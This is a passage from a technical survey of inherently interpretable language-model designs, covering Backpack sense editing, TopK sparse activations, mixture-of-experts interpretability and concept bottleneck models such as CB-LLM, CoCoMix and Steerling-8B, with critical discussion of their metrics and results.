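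The edit to the transformer is a weak baseline. It adapts a method that was designed for fixed word vectors and subtracts the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". In a transformer, the edited embedding then passes through 12 non-linear layers, so there was little reason to expect a predictable effect. The failure of this edit doesn't show that an edit nearer the output would also fail.

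Removing a sense can also have side effects, which Hewitt and colleagues did not measure. Sense 10 of "nurse" favours the word "professional" most, so removing that sense makes "professional" less likely too.

Skianis and colleagues measured such effects in Backpacks they trained themselves, using 20 professions and six sentence openings. For each noun, they used the scores to find the most gendered sense. In a 170-million-parameter Backpack, removing that sense reduced the typical ratio between the pronouns from about 5.7 to 3.3. The probabilities of other words changed little, with a KL divergence from the original probabilities of 0.052 (zero would mean no change).

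Giving the sense a negative weight instead hardly reduced the bias further and raised the side effects to 0.173. In a model trained with negative weights, the same edit left about the same bias, but the side effects were only 0.056. That advantage reversed in models with 70 million parameters. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, applied the idea to search. They fine-tuned the released Backpack to score how well a passage answers a query, then halved the contributions of the two most gender-sensitive senses of every word. On 1,765 queries without gendered words, their measure of the imbalance between female and male words in the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.053. Ranking quality also fell, from 0.334 to 0.325, on a scale where 1 means a relevant passage always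 comes first.

They did not try halving two other senses, so it is unclear how much the choice of senses mattered. They also put a small non-linear network after the weighted sum, so the senses' contributions no longer add up exactly to the score.

### Characters and words in Chinese

In the Chinese Backpacks, only characters have sense vectors, so most words, including those for most professions, have none of their own. Sun and Hewitt suspected that the model forms a word's meaning by mixing its characters' vectors in roughly fixed proportions. To test this, they put 326 words into seven short prompts and measured how the model divided each sense's weight among a word's characters. These shares varied by no more than 20 percent in over 90 percent of cases. They were most stable for idioms and least stable for loanwords, whose characters often represent only sounds.

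Averaging the sense vectors of a word's characters gives a useful representation of the word, but loses much of its meaning. When Sun and Hewitt tried this, the best sense in their larger model had correlations of 0.38 and 0.43 with human similarity ratings on two tests. The embeddings of an ordinary character-based transformer scored 0.23 and 0.33, while word2vec vectors trained on whole words scored 0.56 and 0.63.

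The mixture can also be hard to interpret. Given the first three characters of a four-character idiom that literally means "drawing legs on a snake", the model correctly predicted the fourth, "legs". None of the 16 senses was enough to predict it alone, and none gave it an unusually high or low score, so a list of each sense's top words would not have explained the prediction.

Debiasing carried over only partly. Sun and Hewitt tested four professions in five sentence openings and removed sense 15 from one character of each profession's name. The ratio between the pronouns fell from 58.1 to 21.3 for "soldier" and from 23.6 to 9.5 for "police". It fell by only about 1 for "actor" and "teacher", which started below 5. In an ordinary transformer, removing the gender direction from the character's embedding lowered the ratio for "soldier" from 70.3 to 55.6 and barely changed it for the other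 three.

Finding the right sense was also harder in Chinese than in English. When Sun and Hewitt compared the vectors for "he" and "she", sense 3 differed most, but reducing it helped only with "police". Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. They suspect that information about gender is spread over several senses.

Edits that shifted the emphasis within a word had some success. For example, the word for "beach" begins with the character for "sand". Multiplying that character's contribution by four, while keeping the word's total contribution the same, made the character for "castle" 1.42 times as likely and the one for "sea" 0.62 times as likely. Emphasizing the other character, which means "beach" or "puddle", had the opposite effect.

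### Changing an association

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to make the word "MacBook" suggest HP instead of Apple. If $e_A$ and $e_H$ are the embeddings of "Apple" and "HP", they replaced each sense vector $c$ of "MacBook" with

$$c' = c - \frac{c\cdot e_A}{\|e_A\|^2}\,e_A + \frac{c\cdot e_A}{\|e_H\|^2}\,e_H$$

The second term removes the part of the vector that points towards "Apple". The third adds to the score of "HP" exactly the score that "Apple" had. A vector that gave "Apple" a score near zero hardly changes. (The formula printed in the paper has a different denominator, apparently by mistake, since the text describes this projection.)

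In one sample from the edited model, a passage about the MacBook went on to discuss HP's computing strategy. A similar edit changed the American football player Tom Brady's team from the Patriots to the Colts. Hewitt and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They published only a few samples, and reported no success rate and no test of whether the edit preserved the model's other knowledge about the MacBook.

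### Learning from one example

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these hand-made edits with training and measured the results. A canonical example is a simple statement of what the model should or should not write, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The model gets one example of each behaviour and is tested on more complex text, such as a paragraph that leads up to the name of the capital. Its loss on general text may rise by at most 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent. The Backpack's loss is about 3 nats, so the strictest limit allows a rise of only 0.00003 nats.

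Their method, sense fine-tuning, first chooses which vectors to train. It scores each sense vector $c$ by

$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t} \alpha_{tc} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general text}}\Big[\sum_{t} \alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first term is the vector's total weight when the model predicts the answer's tokens. The second is the vector's average total weight in general text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that was usually 1,000. The method therefore favours vectors that matter for the example but rarely elsewhere. It picks 5 to 12 vectors per example and freezes almost everything else, including the network that calculates the weights.

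Training moves each chosen vector towards the embedding of the correct word and away from the average embedding of the words the model predicted. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method chose vectors of "aur", a piece of the country's name, and training raised their scores for "Y" and "aren".

The six tasks covered capitals, chief executives, stereotypes, pronouns for professions, verb agreement, and facts about newly prominent people and things. Success meant passing a threshold, such as giving the correct capital a probability of at least 20 percent. The original Backpack succeeded 29.6 percent of the time on average. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from three ways of training it. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

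| Maximum rise in loss | Training all parameters | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Under the strictest limit, sense fine-tuning gained 12.0 points on pronouns and 10.6 on verb agreement, but no more than 2.6 on any other task. It seems much better at changing the relative probability of two known words than at teaching new facts.

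An edited vector keeps its new scores in every context, so an edit can also change predictions it was not meant to change. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model trained to avoid stereotypes about a group could still predict the group's dictionary definition. Under the loosest limit, sense fine-tuning raised the average loss on these definitions by 7.2 nats, from 51.9 to 59.1, compared with 2.1 for LoRA and 0.1 for training all parameters. Under the strictest limit, the loss barely rose.

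Targeted edits are possible in ordinary transformers too. The researchers tested MEMIT, which edits a transformer's feed-forward weights, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Given only the example text, MEMIT gained 2.7 points on capitals and 7.3 on pronouns. When the researchers also marked which words the edit was about, the gains rose to 21.0 and 32.2. The models are too different for a direct comparison with the Backpack, but much of the difficulty is evidently in finding what to edit, which a Backpack's weights make easier.

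### Correcting a larger model

An edited Backpack can also correct a model that has no sense vectors. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues ran the original and edited Backpacks alongside GPT-J-6B, which is 35 times larger and uses the same tokens, and added the difference between their predictions to GPT-J's:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w) = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta\big[\log p_{\text{edited}}(w) - \log p_{\text{original}}(w)\big] + \text{constant}$$

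They set $\beta$ as close to 1 as the limit on loss allowed. Running two Backpacks takes little more compute than running one, because both use the same contextualization weights.

Under the strictest limit, the Backpack correction raised GPT-J's average success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA and none for training all of GPT-J's parameters. Editing GPT-J directly worked better under the looser limits. LoRA gained 6.1 points under the middle limit, compared with 5.6 for the correction. Training all parameters gained 11.5 points under the loosest limit, compared with 8.3 for the correction.

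The win under the strictest limit may be partly due to tuning. The researchers tried 25 training settings for the Backpack and only 10 for GPT-J, although they had found that results depended heavily on these settings.

### Other work since 2025

Few researchers have used or tested sense vectors recently. Gao and colleagues mention only the Chinese models and canonical examples as follow-ups. Apart from these and the work on negative weights and search, there are only two studies, both on adapting existing models.

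In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) adapted an English Backpack to four other languages, using translated sentences to align the mixtures of senses across languages. The adapted models were competitive with models trained from scratch in each language, and needed only a quarter to half as much text in that language.

Cruz and Aji, who had failed to convert a trained transformer into a Backpack, had more success when they kept its final hidden state and added a weighted sum of sense vectors to it. Perplexity stayed at 25.1, though the model can still predict without using the sense vectors. They then used the weights on the senses to match words in sentences to dictionary definitions. This scored 65.0, compared with 56.2 for choosing definitions by their likelihood under the original model, but always choosing the dictionary's first definition scored 65.2.

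They also tested steering on 5,161 words in context. Strengthening one of a word's sense vectors by 20 percent made the substitutes people had suggested for the word more likely in about 90 percent of cases. The average increase was only about 0.1 percent of the original probability, so 10 percent would become 10.01 percent.

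## Keeping only the largest activations in each layer

A Backpack has a readable final state, but the transformer that computes its weights still has ordinary hidden states in every layer. Takahashi and colleagues constrained those states. Their TopK language models have up to 24 layers, and in all but the last two, only 64 of a hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 units may be active. A unit is one position in the vector, and every inactive unit is exactly zero. A state then amounts to a short list of units and their strengths, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that the next layer receives this list itself.

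### The operation and its place in the layer

Let $x$ be a vector and $\tau_k(x)$ its $k$-th largest value. The TopK operation outputs

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \ge \tau_k(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is a simple function such as ReLU. Suppose $x$ is (0.3, 2.1, −3.0, 1.4, 0.9) and $k$ is 2. The second-largest value is 1.4, so the output is (0, 2.1, 0, 1.4, 0).

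The operation ranks entries by value, not absolute size, so it removes −3.0 even though that entry is the furthest from zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) criticizes SAEs that use TopK or ReLU for ignoring negative activations, since many meaningful directions represent one property when positive and the opposite property when negative. A TopK model can still represent both properties, but it needs a separate unit for each.

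Takahashi and colleagues do not write out a whole layer as an equation. However, they apply TopK to each layer's output and describe the resulting hidden states as equivalent to the features of an SAE. That makes sense only if TopK comes after the layer has added its updates to the residual stream:

$$h_\ell = \text{TopK}\big(h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}\big)$$

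If TopK acted on the feed-forward update before it was added to the residual stream, each layer could activate another 64 units and attention would add a dense update, so most units in the stream would soon be nonzero.

With this placement, a TopK layer deletes everything in the residual stream outside the 64 largest values, whereas layers normally only add to the stream. Information from an early layer survives only if its unit stays among the largest or a later layer copies it to another unit before it is deleted. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their codebooks off the residual stream.

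The placement also gives the coordinates a special status they lack in an ordinary residual stream. Rotating the state would change which 64 values are largest, so there is an incentive during training to align useful features with single units.

### Differences from a codebook

Unlike a codebook layer, a TopK layer uses the coordinates of the hidden state as its units, so it has no separate list of learned vectors. It also keeps the strengths of the active units. In the example, the second unit is still 1.5 times as strong as the fourth in the output.

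Most of the information a TopK state can carry is in the strengths of its active units. The choice of 64 units out of 2,048 carries at most 407 bits, and 64 strengths at 16 bits each carry up to another 1,024. The total is about 1/23 of the 32,768 bits a dense state can carry. But keeping the strengths also brings back the ambiguity of weak activations, which Tamkin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

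A codebook or an SAE can have far more entries than the state has dimensions, but a TopK state has no separate dictionary and only one unit per dimension, which limits the number of features. Takahashi and colleagues partly compensated by widening the hidden state while keeping the feed-forward layers at their usual width. If the model needs more features than it has units, it still has to store some of them in superposition.

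### Going from dense to sparse

Takahashi and colleagues trained their models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens. Since standard training methods were developed for dense models, they began with a dense model and introduced the sparsity gradually:

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{TopK}(x)$$

The 64 largest activations always pass through unchanged, and the formula multiplies the others by $\alpha$. Over the first 20 percent of training (4,000 of 20,000 steps), $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and ReLU as $f$, the example gives (0.15, 2.1, 0, 1.4, 0.45). They report that this annealing greatly improved convergence.

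The last two layers stay dense to preserve the model's expressive power near the output, where it must turn the state into scores for 32,000 tokens. An eight-layer version predicted text better with two dense layers than with one or none. But the states closest to the prediction are no easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer.

### Measuring how specialized the units are

Takahashi and colleagues used two measures of specialization. One, token entropy, describes how evenly a unit's total activation is spread over the tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the unit responds to only one token, and about 10.4 if its activation is spread evenly over all 32,000. An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 665 tokens, and an entropy of 9 to about 8,100.

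Semantic entropy is meant to show whether the tokens that activate a unit are related. For each unit, it is calculated from the tokens with the highest average activation. The cosine similarities between the embeddings of every pair of these tokens form a histogram with 1,000 bins, which gives more weight to pairs of common tokens. Semantic entropy is the entropy of this histogram, in bits.

Among 24-layer models, token entropy was 6 to 7 in the sparse layers of TopK models. In ordinary models it was 9.3 to 9.5 in the first few layers, dipped sharply in the middle and ended at 8 to 9. Semantic entropy was 3.0 to 3.7 in the sparse layers and 4.3 to 4.4 in ordinary models, though Takahashi and colleagues give the sparse-layer range as 3.0 to 4.0 in a version from March 2026. Both measures rose sharply in the TopK models' two dense layers, which is good evidence that sparsity caused the difference.

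It is less clear that lower entropy means more readable units. An ordinary unit has a non-zero value at every token, while a TopK unit is active on average at 3 or 6 percent of tokens, depending on the width. A fairer comparison would have kept only the strongest few percent of each ordinary unit's activations, which would probably have lowered its token entropy too.

Semantic entropy is flawed because it measures how varied the similarities are, not how high they are. If a unit responded to just two words, such as "cat" and "parliament", the only similarities would be between each word and itself and between the two words. These fill at most two bins, so the semantic entropy could not exceed 1 bit, and the unit would count as highly specialized even though the words are unrelated.

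Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they scored a sample of the features by how well a language model's descriptions predicted the features' activity. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the random copies scored close to the trained models, although a random network has learned nothing about language.

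Token entropy tended to be lower in the random copies than in the trained models. Features in the random copies often responded to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. Heap and colleagues measured SAE features on their most active examples, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for TopK units. Still, low token entropy may only mean that a unit detects particular words.

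Takahashi and colleagues did not test an untrained TopK model. They found that the lower end of both entropies fell during training, so learning probably contributed to the specialization. But the annealing also made the model sparser during the first fifth of training.

### Steering with a single unit

To test whether units affect the output, Takahashi and colleagues picked some with low semantic entropy and labelled each by hand, based on the tokens that activated it most. They then added a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to one unit's value at every token before applying TopK. A large enough constant keeps the unit among the top 64, displacing the weakest unit that would otherwise have been selected.

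They published four steered continuations of "Once upon a time,". With a "history" unit, the model wrote about people whom the Romans and Greeks called "primitive". With a "science" unit, it wrote about scientists trying to understand a changing world. Both passages are readable and on topic.

The other two are damaged. The "work" unit, which has more to do with machinery than with jobs, produced a story about a power plant that soon deteriorated into "The engine was being driven by a huge engine". The "number" unit produced little except number words joined by colons and the word "from", as in "Three from the five five". The March 2026 version omits this example.

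These examples show that one unit can change the output a great deal. They don't show how often steering works, because Takahashi and colleagues report no success rate, no measure of text quality and no attempt to steer an ordinary model in the same way. The steering experiments with codebooks and Backpacks also had weaknesses, but they did measure how often steering succeeded.

### One unit through training and across layers

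The "work" unit is number 894 in layer 22. Takahashi and colleagues also examined the unit at the same position in the other layers and in checkpoints from earlier in training. For the first 1,000 steps, unit 894 responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers.

Following a feature across layers and checkpoints would be harder with SAEs, because researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer and checkpoint and then have to match up the features. In a TopK model, the residual connection carries unit 894 of one layer directly into unit 894 of the next, so the numbering stays the same across layers.

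However, this is a single unit chosen by hand. If many units keep one meaning throughout the network, they will be easy to track, but the model will have fewer distinct features. Twenty-two sparse layers with 2,048 units each could in principle represent about 45,000 features, compared with 2,048 if every unit had the same meaning in every layer.

### Are the units as readable as SAE features?

Takahashi and colleagues say their models are comparable to SAEs in interpretability, but they did not train an SAE for comparison. They compared TopK units only with the coordinates of an ordinary model's hidden states, which are an easy baseline to beat. Feed-forward neurons would have been a harder test, judging by the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where "key-value memories" means feed-forward layers.

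Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, made the missing comparison for a related design, MoWE. It builds on mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feed-forward step with many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Normally, each expert writes to every coordinate of the residual stream, and the model adds the outputs. In MoWE, each of the 768 experts reads the entire hidden state but writes to only one coordinate. The model picks 38 experts per token, so a feed-forward update changes 38 coordinates and leaves the other 730 unchanged. The residual stream stays dense because attention can write to any coordinate and updates from different layers accumulate.

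Mankash and colleagues gave the coordinates of these updates a similar description score, but corrected it for descriptions vague enough to fit other coordinates. They also trained SAEs on the updates and scored their features the same way.

| Model | Score of its own coordinates | Score of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.268 | – |
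| MoWE | 0.523 | 0.556 |

MoWE's coordinates were thus about as readable as SAE features from an ordinary model that used the same computation per token. An SAE trained on MoWE produced features slightly more readable than MoWE's own coordinates. The scores come from one trained model of each kind, and MoWE had 2.6 times as many parameters as the ordinary transformer. The correction for vague descriptions makes the score stricter than many automated ones, but Mankash and colleagues introduced it themselves. Scoring a random MoWE would be a useful check.

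The standard mixture of experts had the lowest score. This seems to conflict with *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models have fewer unrelated meanings than those in ordinary models, especially when the model uses a smaller share of its experts. But neurons inside the experts can be specialized even if their combined output is hard to interpret. Herbst and colleagues examined those neurons, whereas Mankash and colleagues examined the output, where contributions from several experts overlap.

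Mankash and colleagues also steered MoWE. After "A rectangle has four", the model normally predicts "sides". When they recorded the values of seven coordinates on the prompt "A right angle is 90" and added them to the rectangle prompt, the prediction changed to "degrees". In a larger test, they used 15 coordinates to detect hazardous requests. Each detection triggered a fixed change to seven coordinates, copied from one example of a refusal. The next token began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The corresponding method in the ordinary model produced refusals for only 2 hazardous requests and no harmless ones. The test counted only the next token, so it doesn't show what the model would have written after that. It also restricted the edit to a few coordinates, which suits MoWE better than a model that spreads its features over the whole state.

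### Sparse feed-forward neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies sparsity inside the feed-forward step. The researchers trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 feed-forward neurons in each layer to be active at a time. In the same kind of test, a language model's descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons correctly predicted whether a neuron was active in a new example 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for one with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50 percent. Heap and colleagues found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones better in small models, so this result is probably more meaningful than a similar one from a large model.

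A few neurons were often enough to explain a prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 feed-forward neurons switched off, the probability was still 95 percent of its original value. One of the 11 responded to hunger, and making its value strongly negative lowered the probability of "eat" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin". Across 15 other prompts, the median number of neurons needed was 12.

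Korznikov and colleagues then used the model to test SAEs. Each layer's feed-forward output is a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron, so an SAE with 8,192 features and eight active at a time could in principle recover them exactly. But the closest SAE feature to each real vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The SAE's poor recovery under ideal conditions is a strong argument for building sparsity into the model.

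Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, avoided language-model judges by training on chess games, where the correct state of the board is always known. They found the unit that best detected each property of the board, scored it on precision and recall combined, and averaged the scores. A model with 8,192 feed-forward neurons per layer scored 0.53, and an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a narrower model, scored 0.45, but the wider model had the advantage of twice as many units to choose from. Making activations sparser usually raised the score further, but the sparsest models were not always the most readable.

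In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers instead removed most of the connections. They trained models on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero, and kept one in four activations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The parts of the network needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For this, one neuron detected quotation marks, a second distinguished single from double, and one attention head copied the result to the end of the string.

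Takahashi and colleagues tested the approach on models with up to about a billion parameters and leave open whether it works at larger scales. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that a mild penalty on activations can make billion-parameter models highly sparse with little effect on benchmark results. The goal was speed, though, and sparse activations are not necessarily interpretable.

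## Predictions built as sums of named concepts or prototypes

With a codebook or a TopK model, researchers train the model first and then try to work out what each code or unit stands for. In concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose and name the concepts first, and training then ties each concept to one unit of the network.

### Concept bottleneck models

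In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the input on each concept, and a second function, usually linear, predicts the answer from those scores alone. Each training example needs concept labels as well as the correct answer, and training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the answer.

Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews using three concepts, "good food", "slow service" and "overpriced", with weights of 2, −1 and −1.5. A review with concept scores of 1, 0 and 1 gets a total of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is slightly positive. If the model wrongly detected "overpriced", a user can set that score to 0, and the total rises to 2.

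Three concept scores might be enough to classify a review, but a language model needs more information to write one. After "The waiter brought us a bottle of", it has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and the three scores don't indicate whether "wine" or "water" should come next. Gao and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of strict bottlenecks, which may discard information that the task needs but the concepts don't cover.

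The usual remedy is to add a side channel, a group of units with no assigned meaning that also feeds into the prediction. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues added one to generative models in 2024, along with a penalty meant to keep its contents distinct from the named concepts. Ismail later led the design of Steerling-8B, the largest model of this kind discussed here.

### CB-LLM: a few concepts and a side channel

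*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a model called CB-LLM, one for classifying text and one for generating it. The classifier has no side channel. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset. To avoid labelling every text by hand, Sun and colleagues scored each concept by the dot product of its vector with the text's, using a sentence-embedding model. They then set a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had proposed it for a class other than the text's true class. This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, roughly to the level of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

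The correction also makes the concept names less accurate. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that complains about prices gets a score of zero for "overpriced". The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall".

An experiment with this unit supports the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the predictions for 2,726 restaurant reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a complaint about prices in 79 percent of these reviews. In the rest, either that model missed the complaint or the unit had responded to something else.

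The version that writes text starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The final hidden state goes to both a layer of named concepts and a side channel, and a linear output layer takes both as input. Because the output layer could rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts, Sun and colleagues used adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to identify the concept from the side channel, and trained the side channel to make the classifier give every concept the same probability.

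They steered the model by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then had it write 100 tokens without a prompt. Another classifier checked whether the text matched the concept. The table gives the percentage of texts that matched, and the "chance" column gives the average percentage expected if steering had no effect.

| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
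|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50 | 69 | 95 |
| News | 4 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 7 | 21 | 76 |

Adversarial training clearly helped on all four datasets. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, but that is fair only for the film reviews.

The concepts in these experiments were the datasets' own classes, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. With so few named concepts, the side channel must supply nearly everything else the model needs to write a sentence. The results show that a named unit can control a text's topic or sentiment, but the choice of individual words remains mostly unexplained. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticizes CB-LLMs for being specific to one task and for needing another language model to propose their concepts.

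### CoCoMix: concepts from a sparse autoencoder

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the features of an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) as its concepts instead of making a list. Other researchers had trained the SAE on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The paper's method, CoCoMix, trains a new language model to predict both the next token and these features.

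For each token of the training text, they multiplied every feature's activation by the gradient of GPT-2's loss with respect to that feature. This estimates how much the feature affects the prediction of the next token. The highest-scoring features became labels, and the new model learned to predict them from its hidden state partway through its layers. It keeps only its strongest predictions and compresses them into a single vector, $\hat{c}_t$. It then inserts this vector into the sequence after the token's own state:

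$$h_1,\ \hat{c}_1,\ h_2,\ \hat{c}_2,\ \dots,\ h_t,\ \hat{c}_t$$

The remaining layers can attend to the inserted vectors as they attend to words. But the ordinary hidden states also continue to those layers, so CoCoMix is not a bottleneck. Like ConceptLM, it gives the model an extra prediction task and more information. A 1.4-billion-parameter CoCoMix model matched an ordinary one with 21.5 percent fewer training tokens, though the inserted vectors add computation. Training the model to predict the features helped a little by itself, while inserting the vectors without that training had little effect.

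Tack and colleagues demonstrate steering only with examples. After the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", one unsteered continuation described a ticketing system. When they strengthened a feature for website addresses, the model named Ticketmaster.com instead. Strengthening the same feature in GPT-2 also produced website addresses, which suggests the new model learned to use the feature in a similar way. A feature for months and years produced phrases such as "by the end of the year", but some of the text was garbled.

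The concepts come from an SAE, so they inherit its problems. If a GPT-2 feature has a misleading label, the new model will learn to predict that feature with the same misleading label. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random components get similar interpretability scores, which is a reason for caution here too.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs presented a much more ambitious design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 33,732 named concepts. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens before teaching it to follow instructions.

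Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to fill in hidden tokens from the ones it can see. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens, fills them in one at a time, choosing the one it is most confident about at each step, and then moves to the next block. The concept layer doesn't depend on this way of generating text, and Guide Labs also tested it in smaller models that generate text from left to right.

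The layer sits between the transformer and the output matrix. It rewrites the final hidden state $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \sum_{i} k_i K_i \;+\; \sum_{j} u_j U_j \;+\; \varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is the learned vector of a known concept, which had a name before training began. Each $U_j$ is the vector of a discovered concept, which the model learned without a label. The activations $k_i$ and $u_j$ lie between 0 and 1. The model has about three times as many discovered concepts as known ones. In the final version, it uses only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest discovered concepts at each token, so the list for one prediction has at most 160 entries. The leftover term, $\varepsilon$, is the rest of $h$.

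Since the output matrix is linear, the logit of a word $y$ splits in the same way. If $W_y$ is that word's row in the matrix, then

$$\text{logit}(y) = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the model is choosing between "cake" and "bread", and only three concepts are active.

| Part of the state | Activation | Score for "cake" | Contribution to "cake" | Score for "bread" | Contribution to "bread" |
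|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: baking | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Known concept: birthdays | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| A discovered concept | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Leftover term | – | – | 0.3 | – | 0.8 |
| Logit | – | – | 5.2 | – | 3.4 |

The difference of 1.8 makes "cake" about six times as likely as "bread". Baking contributes most to the logit of "cake", but it contributes just as much to "bread", so the preference for "cake" comes from the birthday concept. If we switch that concept off and leave everything else unchanged, the logits become 3.2 and 3.9, and "bread" becomes twice as likely as "cake". A list of the largest contributions to a single word can therefore be misleading about why the model prefers that word, even though every number in the list is exact.

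The parts would add up exactly to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random, because Guide Labs defines the leftover term as whatever the concepts don't cover. The decomposition is informative only if training makes the concepts account for much of the prediction and keeps their meanings consistent with their names.

Even then, the breakdown doesn't explain the activations, just as a Backpack's breakdown doesn't explain its weights. Unlike Steerling-8B's concept layer, a Backpack at least shows which word each vector belongs to. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

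The concept vectors far outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state, so they can't all be perpendicular, and a state that contains one concept will partly resemble other concepts. Giving each concept its own vector therefore doesn't let the layer avoid superposition, as the company claims it does. The layer does provide an explicit list of the directions and their activations, which researchers would otherwise have to recover from the finished model.

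### Teaching the layer its concepts

Steerling-8B's training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. The concept loss teaches the known concepts their names. The labels apply to passages of roughly 150 tokens of ordinary text, or 256 of mathematics or code, and don't say which tokens express a concept. The model therefore combines a concept's activations $k_t$ over the hidden tokens of a passage into the probability that it appears at least once:

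$$p = 1 - \prod_{t}(1-k_t)$$

If the activation is 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, $p$ is 0.75. The loss compares $p$ with the passage's label. A high activation at a single token is enough to make $p$ high, so the model can activate the concept at whichever tokens help its predictions.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled known concepts. The independence loss penalizes linear correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that they don't store the same information. Guide Labs also randomly removed the leftover term during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

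Early in training, the model's concept predictions are poor. Guide Labs therefore replaced them with the correct labels always at first, about half the time by the end of the main training run, and never by the end of a second, shorter run. This also helps limit concept leakage, in which an activation carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

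No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a 24-billion-parameter language model write short tags for each passage. A passage about fishing in the Pokémon cartoon received tags such as "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques".

This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates. Atlas turned the tags into vectors and used k-means to sort them into 80,000 clusters. A language model then rated how coherent each cluster was. Its ratings eliminated about 17,000 clusters, and it wrote a name and description for each of the others. After merging clusters with similar meanings, Guide Labs had about 33,600 concepts. It added short lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment. It then trained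 a much smaller model to assign the concepts and ran that model over 1.5 trillion tokens.

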